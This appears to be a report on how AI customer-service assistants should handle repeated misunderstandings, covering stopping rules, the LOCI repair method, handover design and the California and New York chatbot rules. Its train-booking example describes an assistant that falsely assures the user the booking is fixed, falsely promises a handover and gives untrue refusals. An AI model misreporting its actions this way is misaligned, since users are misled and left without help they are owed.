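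The number three comes from the values built into the system, whose probability networks the researchers first constructed by hand. They illustrate the switch with one conversation and don't compare it with other rules. Mazza and Levi's customer-service rule also triggers at three requests, but this doesn't show that three is the right number.

Repeated corrections should lower a system's confidence in its interpretation. Quartet keeps a record of its repairs, and if acting on a guess has repeatedly gone wrong, it lowers the value it assigns to doing so again in similar circumstances. In the train booking, the assistant should treat "outward" as less plausible after each objection, however sure it was at the start.

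### How many attempts are worth making?

The earlier stopping rule, which compares *p* × *B* with *C*, can also set a limit on attempts. Suppose one more attempt costs 1 unit of time and effort, handing the user to a person costs *H* units, and the attempt works with probability *p*. Handing over now costs *H*. Trying once more, and handing over only if that fails, costs on average

1 + (1 − *p*) × *H*

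This is less than *H* when *pH* is greater than 1, so the system should try again only while that holds.

If a handover costs as much as four attempts, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above 0.25. Suppose the chance is 0.6 for the first attempt, 0.35 for the second and 0.15 for the third. Then *pH* is 2.4, 1.4 and 0.6, so the system should make two attempts and then hand over. The table shows the average cost of each plan.

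| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Hand over at once | 4.00 |
| Make one attempt, then hand over | 2.60 |
| Make up to two attempts, then hand over | 2.44 |
| Make up to three attempts, then hand over | 2.54 |
| Never hand over | 3.13 |

The last row assumes that every attempt from the third onward has a 15 percent chance of success. Stopping one attempt too late adds only 0.1 to the average, so having a limit matters more than its exact value. The average doesn't show the effect on the 26 percent of users whose first two attempts both fail. Without a handover, they would need between six and seven more attempts on average, whereas a handover counts as four.

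A company could estimate these chances from its own records by counting how often conversations that reached a third attempt went on to succeed. Difficult requests will make up an unusually large share of those conversations, but that doesn't matter for setting a limit, because the limit will apply to the same kind of conversation.

The rule assumes that a failed attempt does no damage beyond its own cost. If each failure does extra damage *D*, such as a change fee, the chance of success has to be greater than

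(1 + *D*) / (*H* + *D*)

When *H* is 4 and *D* is 2, the threshold rises from 25 to 50 percent, and the system should stop after one attempt. A question that changes nothing has no such penalty, so an assistant can still ask about a booking when making another one would be too risky.

Looking only one step ahead also goes wrong when a failed attempt makes the next one more likely to succeed. Suppose the next attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, but its failure would reveal enough to give the one after it an 80 percent chance. With *H* at 4, a system following the rule would stop, at a cost of 4, although planning for both attempts would reduce the expected cost to 2.44. A clarifying question often works this way. It can't move a train by itself, but the answer can help the next action succeed, so a designer should count the question and that action as one attempt.

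For the same reason, *p* should be the chance that the best move still available will succeed. If asking the user to repeat has failed twice, asking again may have a 15 percent chance of working, while offering a choice between the two journeys may still have a 60 percent chance. In that case, the system should change its approach before it considers stopping.

If nobody is on duty at night, *H* might also include the wait until morning. A larger difficulty is deciding whose interests *H* should reflect. A user may find a handover about as tiresome as four attempts, while the company, which pays for staff, may consider it as expensive as 20. At a 15 percent chance of success, *pH* is 0.6 for the user and 3 for the company. A company that counts only its own expenses will keep the user in the conversation long after the user would want to leave.

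### Finding the detail that is wrong

Handing over is less urgent if the system can work out which detail it misunderstood. Morosini and colleagues' LOCI (Localization Of Corrupted Inferences, October 2026) is a method for tracing a rejected result to a misreading. It starts from a list of everything the user might want, and each possible request implies a different explanation of the failure. For example, the recorded journey is wrong if the user wanted the train home, while the recorded fare is wrong if they wanted a flexible ticket.

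After the user rejects a proposal, LOCI removes it from the list and gives every remaining request a weight. For each recorded detail *i*, the weight of a possible request *x* is

*L*ᵢ(*x*) = *ρ*ᵢ if *x* fits the detail, or (1 − *ρ*ᵢ) × *q*ᵢ(*x*) if it doesn't

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the detail's reliability, the chance before the failure that the assistant recorded it correctly. The error weight *q*ᵢ(*x*) reflects how likely the assistant was to make that mistake if the user wanted *x*. LOCI multiplies the weights for all the details by the request's prior probability and scales the results to add up to 1. The result, *b*(*x*), is its belief about what the user wants.

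The corruption score of a detail is the total belief in requests that contradict it:

*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*), over every *x* that doesn't fit detail *i*

A request that contradicts two details adds to both scores, so LOCI can find several mistakes at once and the scores needn't add up to 1. Their sum is the expected number of wrong details.

The system then takes the detail with the highest score. If that score is below a lower threshold, the system keeps everything and carries on. If the score is between the lower and upper thresholds, it asks the user to verify the detail. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, it deletes ("masks") the detail without asking. After verifying or masking one detail, it moves on to the next.

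### The train booking as a calculation

Suppose there are two possible journeys, two dates and two fares, giving eight possible requests, all equally likely beforehand. The assistant has recorded the outward journey, the 13th and the cheapest fare. The user stated the date and fare explicitly, so each has a reliability of 0.95. "My train" could have meant either train, so the journey has a reliability of only 0.7. The error weight is 1 throughout.

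The user rejects the recorded combination, which leaves seven.

| Possible request | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Home, 13th, cheapest | 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 73.5% |
| Outward, another date, cheapest | 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 | 9.0% |
| Outward, 13th, flexible | 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 9.0% |
| Home, another date, cheapest | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 | 3.9% |
| Home, 13th, flexible | 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 3.9% |
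| Outward, another date, flexible | 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Home, another date, flexible | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.2% |

The four rows with the journey home add up to about 0.81, which is the recorded journey's corruption score. The date and fare each score about 0.14. The journey's score falls between the illustrative thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, so the system checks the journey, perhaps by asking, "Did you want to change your outward train?"

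If the user says no, the system deletes "outward" and keeps the date and fare, whose scores are below 0.3. If the user says yes, the rejection is still unexplained, and the scores for the date and fare rise to about 0.51 each, so the system would ask about one of them next. A tired user who answers "yes" without reading carefully would therefore cause the system to question details that were already right.

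The result depends on the reliabilities. If all three details had a reliability of 0.9, each would score 0.37, and the calculation would give no reason to suspect the journey first. A developer could estimate the reliabilities by running the first message several times and counting how often each interpretation comes up. The calculation uses only the fact that the user rejected the booking. An assistant should also use the user's words, "No, I meant the return ticket", which are ambiguous but give better evidence than the rejection alone.

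### How well does selective repair work?

Morosini and colleagues tested LOCI mainly on Twenty Questions, in which the assistant identifies a hidden animal, food, object or place by asking yes-or-no questions. In one version, they inserted errors so that they knew which answers the assistant had misinterpreted. At the highest error rate, the answer LOCI flagged first was a real error in 74.4 percent of failed games. The figure was 62.8 percent for a simpler method that counts how many possibilities would reopen if each answer were removed. When errors were rare, the two methods were almost equal, at 50.9 and 50.0 percent. LOCI's advantage came mainly from games with several mistakes.

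In a second version, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the questions and played the user, so misinterpretations arose on their own. The researchers also tried the method on written conversations from MultiWOZ about finding hotels, restaurants and attractions, changing one detail in each message they corrupted. The table shows the average number of extra questions, checks and wrong guesses before the system recovered.

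| Method | Twenty Questions | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 41.8 | 3.17 |
| Best simpler way of choosing a suspect, always check | 20.2 | 3.33 |
| LOCI, always check | 12.0 | 3.22 |
| LOCI, always delete | 11.1 | 2.13 |
| LOCI, choose between keeping, checking and deleting | 8.1 | 2.63 |

The earlier figure of 46 to 79 percent fewer extra turns comes from the Twenty Questions games with naturally arising errors, and compares the full LOCI method with the best alternative for each of the four subjects. Apart from starting again, those alternatives had to check every suspected error with the user, while LOCI could skip checks. When LOCI also had to check every time, it still needed 35 to 50 percent fewer extra turns. Finding the error more accurately therefore accounts for much of the gain, and the choice of action accounts for the rest.

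Starting again did badly in Twenty Questions because it discarded every answer except that the last guess was wrong. The same model then had to ask everything again, with the same chance of misunderstanding the replies. In MultiWOZ, one reliable answer could replace a lost detail, so starting again did slightly better than LOCI with constant checking, and deleting suspect details without checking them did best.

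The train booking is more like MultiWOZ. It has few details, and the user can supply any of them in a word or two. An assistant could delete "outward" and ask "Which journey?", which would be about as quick as checking its old answer. Careful checking is more useful when a conversation contains many details that took effort to establish, as in a long diagnosis of a computer fault.

LOCI needs a list of possible requests that includes the right one. A rail company can list journeys, dates and fares, but nobody can list every speech that a user might want help writing. The experiments also assumed that users answer checks correctly. Real users make mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that answering questions can make people less careful about what follows.

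The estimates of reliability may matter less than they seem to. In the natural Twenty Questions games, the average number of turns stayed between 8.4 and 9.8 as the assumed reliability varied from 0.5 to 0.95, with no clear difference between the settings. When half the answers were wrong, however, assuming that 90 percent were right reduced the accuracy of the first suspect from 74.4 to 64.3 percent. The method then gave too little weight to requests that contradicted several recorded answers, even when those answers were wrong.

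A user who has changed their mind is a harder case. LOCI assumes a fixed goal, and the researchers cut the MultiWOZ conversations short before any change of requirements. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned single requests into conversations in which a simulated user added details, revised earlier ones and switched tasks, twice each, before arriving at the original request. GPT-5.5 solved 99 percent of the maths problems when it received the whole problem at once and 80.5 percent after the six changes. Its score on database queries fell from 80 to 71 percent.

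If a user asks for a restaurant in New York and then for one in Brooklyn, a repair method should update the location, but shouldn't count the change as evidence that the assistant records locations badly.

### Restating the request

An assistant can also try to recover without locating the error, by gathering the whole request in one place. Laban and Hayashi tested this by adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said, which recovered about half of the lost performance. They also tested a version in which every message restated all the earlier information and added a new piece.

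Repeating everything at each turn worked less well than restating it once at the end. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.8 percent and GPT-4o 65.3 percent, about 5 and 11 points lower. Repeating at each turn leaves the assistant's earlier answers in the conversation and gives it a message that looks complete before it has all the facts. The experiment didn't test whether this caused the difference.

Laban and Hayashi call the single restatement unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. This objection is weaker during recovery, because a user's correction gives the assistant an obvious moment to restate the request, even if more corrections follow.

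The next table compares remedies for GPT-4o-mini on the same four tasks. The results for the two kinds of repetition come from Laban and Hayashi, and the others come from Liu and colleagues, who put the pieces of each request in a more natural order. The loss is the gap between the model's score when it receives the request in pieces and its score when it receives the original complete request. The score with the complete request was about 87 percent in both studies.

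| Remedy | Score with pieces | Score with remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything once, at the end | 50.4% | 66.5% | 44% |
| Repeat everything at each turn | 50.4% | 61.8% | 31% |
| Use a plain summary of the conversation | 53.6% | 54.7% | 3% |
| Retrieve facts with a memory tool | 53.6% | 56.5% | 9% |
| Have a second model rewrite the request | 53.6% | 73.9% | 61% |

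Summarising a long conversation, though an obvious step, gave weak results. It helped with code but lowered the score on database queries from 52.5 to 44.9 percent. A summary can leave out the one condition that determines the answer, or include something the assistant made up.

### Starting a new conversation

Laban and Hayashi advise users to start again when an assistant gets confused. They suggest asking it, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and taking the result to a new conversation. The closest evidence for this advice is their test with all the pieces in one opening message, in which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o recovered more than 90 percent of the loss.

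That result is close to the best a fresh start could achieve, because the researchers supplied the complete list of pieces. An assistant that has misunderstood the user might instead write a summary such as "You want to move your outward train to the 13th at the cheapest fare," which would carry the mistake into the new conversation as though the user had asked for it. The new assistant would also lack the earlier messages that could have exposed the error. The user should read the summary before using it, and a system that restarts automatically should show it to them.

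A new conversation also gives the model another chance to produce a good answer, since its results vary so much between runs. This helps most when the user can recognise a good answer, such as a working program, and less when the user has no way to check the answer, as with a fare.

### Dropping the assistant's earlier replies

A less drastic restart keeps the user's messages and removes the assistant's. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested this on 2,973 conversations in which the user revealed a request piece by piece. The researchers replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

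The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the assistant's replies corrected 303 of 595 failures (51 percent) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (15 percent) into failures. An assistant that always removed its replies would therefore lose many good answers. Removing them only after a user had rejected a result would avoid most of that harm, provided the user was right, because the rejected answer would already be a failure.

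A new answer sometimes fixes a failure by luck, so the researchers checked for this in 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B. Removing the old replies raised the average score by 0.36 more than regenerating the last answer with the history intact. They had picked many of these conversations because the model had done badly in them, so the gain would be smaller in ordinary use.

The effect depended on the task. Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 0.22 when it had to issue commands to other software, but lowered them by 0.13 when it had to write code. An earlier wrong command is mostly a distraction, but an earlier draft of a program may contain work worth keeping. Overall, four of the five models did better without their replies, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse.

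When researchers removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64 percent of the conversations contained at least one reply whose removal improved the result. But only about 32 percent of the individual removals helped, while 58 percent made no difference and 11 percent made the result worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether removing it would help, so deleting the oldest or most recent reply is not a reliable way to remove a harmful one. The researchers identified harmful replies by trying each removal and scoring the result against a known answer, which a live system can't do.

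Real conversations depend less on the assistant's replies than these constructed ones might suggest. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* compared four models on logged chats and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those from the full history. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly, and also removing the user's earlier messages lowered it greatly. About 36 percent of the later user messages made sense on their own.

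*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* also examined whether earlier replies harmed later answers in 150 conversations with GPT-5.2. Another model judged that 14 percent of the answers inappropriately carried over something from an earlier reply. Most often, the assistant followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. For example, one user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The assistant kept a setting meant for UMAP, which introduced a bug.

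When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, every flagged case of the three most common kinds disappeared. This is good evidence that the content of the replies, not just the length of the conversation, caused the problem. It isn't evidence that the new answers were better, since a model without its old code can't reuse the good parts either.

These results support keeping short, accurate records of what the assistant did and removing its explanations and guesses. In the train booking, that would mean keeping "Moved outward train to the 13th, user objected" and removing the assistant's two confident assurances that everything was now in order.

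### Having another model rewrite the request

Liu and colleagues call the second model in the last row of that table the mediator. It writes the request in the user's voice, and the assistant works from that. Using the mediator raised the average score from 48.5 to 72.6 percent on GPT-5.2 and from 60.8 to 81.9 percent on DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Both gains recovered roughly 60 percent of the loss, as with GPT-4o-mini.

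The mediator follows rules that another model derives from examples, each pairing a failed conversation with the complete request that would have succeeded. The researchers used five examples from each task. One rule was to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. This rule may explain part of the mediator's advantage over a plain summary, but it would fail when a user picks "the second one" from a list the assistant wrote.

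In the experiments, the researchers could supply the correct request because they had written the test. A company would have to find conversations in which the user eventually got what they wanted, then use the last message to work out what the earlier ones meant. It couldn't do this for users who gave up, whose ways of speaking may be the ones the mediator most needs to learn.

The rewriting can also make a misunderstanding harder to catch. If the mediator interprets "return ticket" as the outward journey, the assistant receives a clear instruction to change the outward train, without the original ambiguity or the user's objections. Showing the rewritten request to the user would expose the mistake but add a turn, which is worthwhile for a booking with a change fee.

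Rewriting the request or starting a new conversation doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. After two wrong bookings, the user may hold tickets for trains they never wanted, and an assistant that starts again without a record of them could report success as soon as it reschedules the journey home. The system has to keep the list of completed actions through every kind of restart, because the assistant or a person still has to cancel the wrong tickets.

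## How should a system admit its limit and hand over?

In the train booking, the user now holds two outward tickets for the 13th, and the assistant may have no tool for cancelling either. Once another attempt isn't worth making, the assistant should tell the user the current state of the booking and pass the conversation to someone who can fix it, with enough detail that the user doesn't have to explain everything again.

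### What a good admission contains

After two wrong bookings, the user needs to know what the assistant understood, what it didn't, what it has already done, and what they can do next. The assistant could write:

"You want a train on the 13th at the cheapest fare, but I can't tell whether 'return ticket' means the journey home or both journeys. I've moved your outward train from the 10th to the 13th and bought a second outward ticket for the same day. I can't cancel tickets, but a colleague can. The wait is about eight minutes. You can type 'agent' to join the queue, or make the changes yourself on the bookings page."

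Stating the date and fare saves the user from typing them again and lets them object if either is wrong. Saying that "return ticket" was unclear could shorten the rest of the conversation, because the user can reply "just the journey home". The list of completed bookings matters because the user may not know about the second ticket and could end up paying for both. The next step has to be something the user can do, so a link to a general help page wouldn't count.

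The message also states the misunderstanding and the missing tool separately. If the assistant wrote only "I can't do that", the user wouldn't know whether explaining again would help.

On the telephone, the same message would take about half a minute to hear, so a spoken system should probably start with the offer of a transfer ("Say 'agent' for a colleague, about eight minutes") and give most of the detail to the person taking over.

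The case for this form of admission is mostly reasoning, since few studies have tested systems that explain what went wrong.

### Three worse replies

| Reply | In the train booking | What the user probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Bare apology | "I'm so sorry for the confusion. I understand how frustrating this must be." | Makes the same request a fourth time |
| Vague refusal | "I'm unable to help with that." | Rewords the request, or gives up |
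| False promise | "I've passed this to our bookings team, who will email you today," when it has sent nothing | Waits for the email |

A bare apology is polite, but it doesn't tell the user what the assistant got wrong or give any sign that the next attempt will be different.

A vague refusal can be worse than an apology if it is untrue. An assistant that can change return journeys but has misread the request might write "I'm unable to help with that", and the user would then give up on a request that one more word could have clarified. A true refusal at least stops the user wasting more time, but they still don't know where to go for help.

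The false promise does the most damage because it sounds as if the problem has been handled, so the user stops looking for help. They may find out only on the morning of the 13th that nobody saw the request. Such a promise is like the invented accounts described earlier, but it concerns the future as well as the past. A language model can easily produce one because "I've passed this to our team" is common in the customer-service writing it learned from.

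A developer can prevent most false promises of a handover with ordinary code. The program would create the request for staff, wait for a reference number, and only then let the assistant tell the user that a colleague has the case. If no reference number comes back, the assistant has to tell them that the handover failed.

### Trust after the third mistake

Much research on repairing trust covers a single mistake. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work on a task with a robot that made repeated mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot apologised for its mistakes, denied them, explained them or promised to do better.

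The robot apologised, explained, promised to do better or denied fault after repeated mistakes, but none of these responses fully restored how trustworthy, competent or principled people thought it was. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst throughout.

If the same holds for assistants, the choice between apologising and explaining matters little for trust, but designers should make sure that the assistant never denies its mistake. An assistant can do so without anyone intending it, by misstating what the user asked for. An explanation may still be the best choice, since it can tell the user something useful even when it doesn't increase trust.

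The aim should be for people to trust a system about as much as it deserves, not to restore full trust. A robot that has made three mistakes on one task is probably less reliable than it first seemed, so someone who trusted it as much as before would be misjudging it.

Working beside a robot also differs from chatting with an assistant that the user keeps trying to correct. Research on language-model assistants has dealt more with how they word an admission than with repeated failure. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine that answered in the style of a language model. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, which made their own answers more accurate.

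Admitting a limit may therefore reduce users' trust in the assistant somewhat but still leave them better off. However, each question in that experiment was separate, so the results can't show how people react when an assistant admits for the third time that it doesn't know which train they mean.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity". It also wants Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and about any mistakes. Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A business that builds a product on Claude can narrow what the model does but can't stop it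 from telling users this.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to state their assumptions when they go ahead without asking. A model that can't complete a task with enough confidence should say so and may offer partial results. OpenAI prefers this to a doubtful answer given without warning.

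Under these rules, the assistant in the train booking should have asked which train the user meant before changing anything, and it should not have made the false promise.

Neither document, in those versions, sets a number of failed attempts after which the model should change its approach or stop. The guidance is mostly about the model's next reply, so an assistant could follow it at every turn, asking a reasonable question each time, and still keep a user in the conversation for ten turns. Leaving this open is understandable, since the developer of a general model doesn't know whether a given business has staff on duty or how serious a mistake would be. But it means the business has to set the limit, and some have reason to set it high.

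### What should travel with the user

A handover works only if the person taking over can start where the assistant stopped. For the train booking, the assistant would need to pass on something like this.

| What to pass on | In the train booking |
|---|---|
| The request in the user's own words | "Move my train to the 13th, cheapest fare please", "No, I meant the return ticket", "the RETURN" |
| The assistant's best reading, marked as a guess | Probably wants to travel home on the 13th instead of the 15th, but may mean both journeys |
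| What the assistant has changed | Moved the outward train from the 10th to the 13th, then bought a second outward ticket for the 13th |
| What someone may need to undo | Put the outward journey back to the 10th, cancel the extra ticket, refund any fees |
| What the assistant has told the user | A colleague can cancel tickets, and the wait is about eight minutes |
| Who the user is | Booking reference, and whether the user has passed the identity check |

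A handover should begin with the user's own words, because the assistant may repeat its misreading in a summary, and the colleague who takes over might then make the same wrong booking a third time.

The person taking over can check the guess with a question the user can answer in one word, such as "You want to go out on the 10th as you first booked, and come home on the 13th?" Asking also catches mistakes in the assistant's note, which matters because a member of staff with six other chats open may not read past the first line.

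Passing the result of the identity check to the human agent saves the user from answering security questions again, though some businesses will want to repeat the check before they refund money. The handover should also include anything the assistant promised, which is easy to forget. If the assistant told the user there would be no fee, the agent needs to know that before mentioning one.

The colleague also needs to be able to fix the problem. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a representative who takes down the complaint but can't reverse the charge or reach anyone who can, which leaves the customer still stuck. For the train booking, the system should send the customer to someone who can cancel tickets, even if another queue is shorter.

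When the queue for a human agent is long, another quick attempt can be worth making even if it will probably fail. The assistant should put the user in the queue at once and keep trying to help while they wait, as long as it only asks questions and runs searches that can't make the booking worse. At night, when nobody is on duty, it can take a message and say when someone will reply.

### Why a business might put off the handover

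Businesses often judge a chatbot by containment, the share of conversations that never reach staff. Brinsa points out that a customer who gave up after the third irrelevant answer counts the same as one whose problem the chatbot solved, because neither reached a person.

Suppose a supplier earns £1 for every conversation that ends without a member of staff. A user's request has failed twice, another attempt has a 15 percent chance of success, and 30 percent of users leave if it fails. Handing over now earns the supplier nothing. If it makes one more attempt and hands over only the users who stay, it earns on average

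0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405

or about 40p. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from users who left without getting what they wanted. The supplier would earn more still by making the attempt tedious, so that more of them left.

A company that runs its own chatbot has a similar incentive to avoid handovers, because each conversation the chatbot keeps saves some staff time. The company also bears some of the consequences when the chatbot fails, including refunds, lost customers and people who come back angrier the next day. But these come later and often affect another department's budget, while the saving is immediate.

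A chatbot sometimes has good reason to delay a handover. If it passed on every question about opening hours, people who had been charged twice would wait longer for help. The problem arises when companies pay for conversations that end without a handover but don't check what happened to the user. A contract could reduce this problem by withholding payment when the same customer returns with the same problem within a few days, although this would still miss unresolved cases where the customer never returns.

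### Bank chatbots in 2023

Regulators had noticed the problem before language models became common in customer service. In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, published in June 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about 37 percent of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The bureau noted that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one, and cited an estimate that chatbots saved businesses about 70 cents per customer interaction.

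The bureau described customers who got stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. It was concerned about legal harm as well as wasted time. US law gives banks duties when a customer disputes a transaction, and a bank may breach them if its chatbot fails to recognise a dispute. The customer can then lose a legal right or be delayed in exercising it.

The report drew partly on complaints, which show that a problem exists but not how common it is. It also mostly described older chatbots that followed rules and menus. A modern assistant would recognise many more ways of writing "I didn't make this payment", though it might answer with a fluent paragraph and never open the dispute.

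A chatbot's chance of resolving a problem seems to depend heavily on the kind of problem. Brinsa cites a 2023 survey by Gartner, a research firm, in which customers who used a chatbot got 58 percent of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17 percent of billing disputes. These figures don't compare chatbots with people, and billing disputes are harder for people as well. Still, a business could reasonably allow fewer failed attempts in a billing dispute than in a return before handing over to a person.

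National attempts to deal with this have so far failed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators, reports that President Biden complained of customer-service "doom loops" in 2024 and that two senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would have let customers insist on a transfer to a call centre in the United States. California and New York City have since acted on their own.

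### California's right to reach a person

California's governor approved the Right to Human Customer Service Act (Assembly Bill 1609) on 28 September 2026. Customers can use it from 1 January, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual US revenue, and customers whose account address is in California.

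GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which requires a business to let customers ask for a person during business hours wherever it offers customer service. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once a person has answered, the business must try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. It must not present a chatbot as human.

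The 15-minute figure is therefore one of two options. A business that is short of staff can instead offer an appointment for the next working day, which would be fine for a billing question but useless to someone whose train leaves in the morning. One long wait does not prove a breach either, because a business satisfies the good-faith test by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

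The enacted law sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. GovBuddy's summary, on the same page as the enacted text, gives only "up to $10,000" and adds that the attorney general can write regulations. Both details match earlier versions of the bill. The version list in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that legislators later replaced the single $10,000 maximum with the two-step penalty and removed the power to make regulations. Only public prosecutors, not customers, can bring a case under the law.

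For repeated misunderstanding, the trigger for these duties matters more than the fine. The business has to act when the customer asks for a person, but this law doesn't require it to notice that its chatbot has failed three times or to offer a person unprompted. The user in the train booking never asks for a person, so even if the law covered that booking, the assistant could keep buying outward tickets without breaking this part of it.

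Users may also not know that they can ask for a human. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in June required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" feature. The enacted text keeps only "simple", and a business can comply by responding to commonly understood commands or spoken requests. A chatbot that accepts the word "agent" but never mentions it would seem to meet that standard.

The law also doesn't cover what information the system should pass on when it hands over a user, so a company could connect every caller in ten minutes and still make each of them start again.

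### The objections, and what legislators changed

An early version of the California bill gave businesses five minutes to connect a customer to a person. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, accepted in comments of 25 March 2026 (*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots*) that reaching a person can be difficult. It objected that the time limits were too rigid and that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's aims.

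The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. In its April letter, CalChamber (2026) argued that some calls take longer for good reasons, such as a language barrier or a caller who isn't sure how to put the question, and that each long call makes the next person wait. Fixed limits could push staff to put speed before care. This objection is serious because customers who reach a person after several failures are likely to be the ones with confusing questions, and rushed staff may misunderstand them again.

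Legislators met many of the objections. They raised the limit from five minutes to 15, and an April amendment required only a good-faith effort. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *Customer service chatbots* (2026) that this amendment greatly reduced the burden of complying. Legislators later added the option of an appointment and exempted consumer reporting agencies, as well as hospitals when they communicate about care and payment. According to CalMatters, they also dropped a requirement that businesses run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone.

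The April version of the bill would have required businesses to estimate the wait and let the customer choose between text, email and phone. The enacted text includes neither duty. The estimate would have been useful, since an honest one helps customers decide whether to stay and is among the easiest things a system can offer.

The coalition remained opposed, and in June CalChamber still called the requirements "significantly onerous" and warned that they would raise costs for consumers and possibly worsen service. InternetWorks, an industry group whose arguments the Senate analysis quotes, added that the bill would discourage helpful tools. If a company that offers a chatbot must also provide human agents, it might offer only help pages and forums instead, leaving customers with less support than before.

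Some of InternetWorks' other objections did not match the bill well. It said a free app would face the same rules as a paid subscription, but by then the bill excluded services with a free option. It also said companies would have to offer phone support, but a business with no telephone service didn't have to start one as long as customers could promptly reach a person another way.

Supporters argued that frustrated customers need to reach a person who can solve their problem. The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored the bill, wrote that it would help stop automated tools from being a barrier to getting help. Like the companies, the union has an interest in the outcome, because it also wants to protect its members' jobs. The Senate analysis points out that the bill doesn't prohibit chatbots and only requires companies to provide access to a person as well. But the analysis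 isn't neutral either, and opens by saying of chatbots that "everybody hates them". That goes further than the survey in the Assembly analysis, in which 77 percent found chatbots frustrating and 88 percent preferred talking to a person, but 35 percent said that chatbots solved their problems effectively.

Another survey in the Senate analysis suggests that many people may give up within the 15 minutes the law allows. Of 594 consumers, 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately, but only 16 percent of those, or about 13 percent of everyone asked, would wait 11 minutes or longer. However, a company ran the survey about its own market, and people on a real call may be more patient than they expect, especially if they have already spent ten minutes with the chatbot.

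### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that would require automated systems to provide help in a reasonable and timely manner. The systems would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions, or responding with irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The city called the rule the first of its kind in the country, although California's governor had approved AB 1609 three weeks earlier.

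Brinsa reads the draft as making it a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice to promise customer service and then treat people this way "repeatedly and unreasonably". The city is writing this down partly because the department can't currently challenge an unconscionable practice until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. A bill introduced on 12 November would let the department move faster.

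The rule would apply to companies of any size doing business in the city, and to any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including both old telephone menus and language-model assistants. Businesses would have to disclose the automation at the start. A business that offered no way to reach a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule unless it could show otherwise.

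Brinsa describes the expected route to a human agent as a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is too long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a contact form or a message that says when to expect a reply. In a public comment, one New Yorker described spending over four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's AI phone system just to leave information the pharmacy had requested. They didn't need to speak to a person and would have settled for a voicemail box.

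The draft also addresses the incentive to delay a handover. Brinsa reports that businesses would have to count, at least once a year, the conversations resolved without a transfer and those involving a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. They also couldn't use their reliance on a technology as a defence against any rule the department enforces. If a rail company's assistant falsely promised an email from the bookings team, the company would be responsible for that promise.

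Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. These are small sums for a large company, but Brinsa notes that violators would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed. Samuel Levine, who heads the department, told reporters that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI would probably make this worse. The city cited research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and a centre at Columbia Law School, according to the group's *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

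The proposal fits the failure in the train booking much better than California's law does. The user made one request and received two wrong bookings, and a city inspector could call both replies erroneous even if the user never asked for a person. It is much less clear whether two failures would count as "repeatedly and unreasonably". A fixed number of failures would be easier to enforce, but companies could design their systems to stop one short of it, and a simple question might warrant fewer attempts than a complicated fault.

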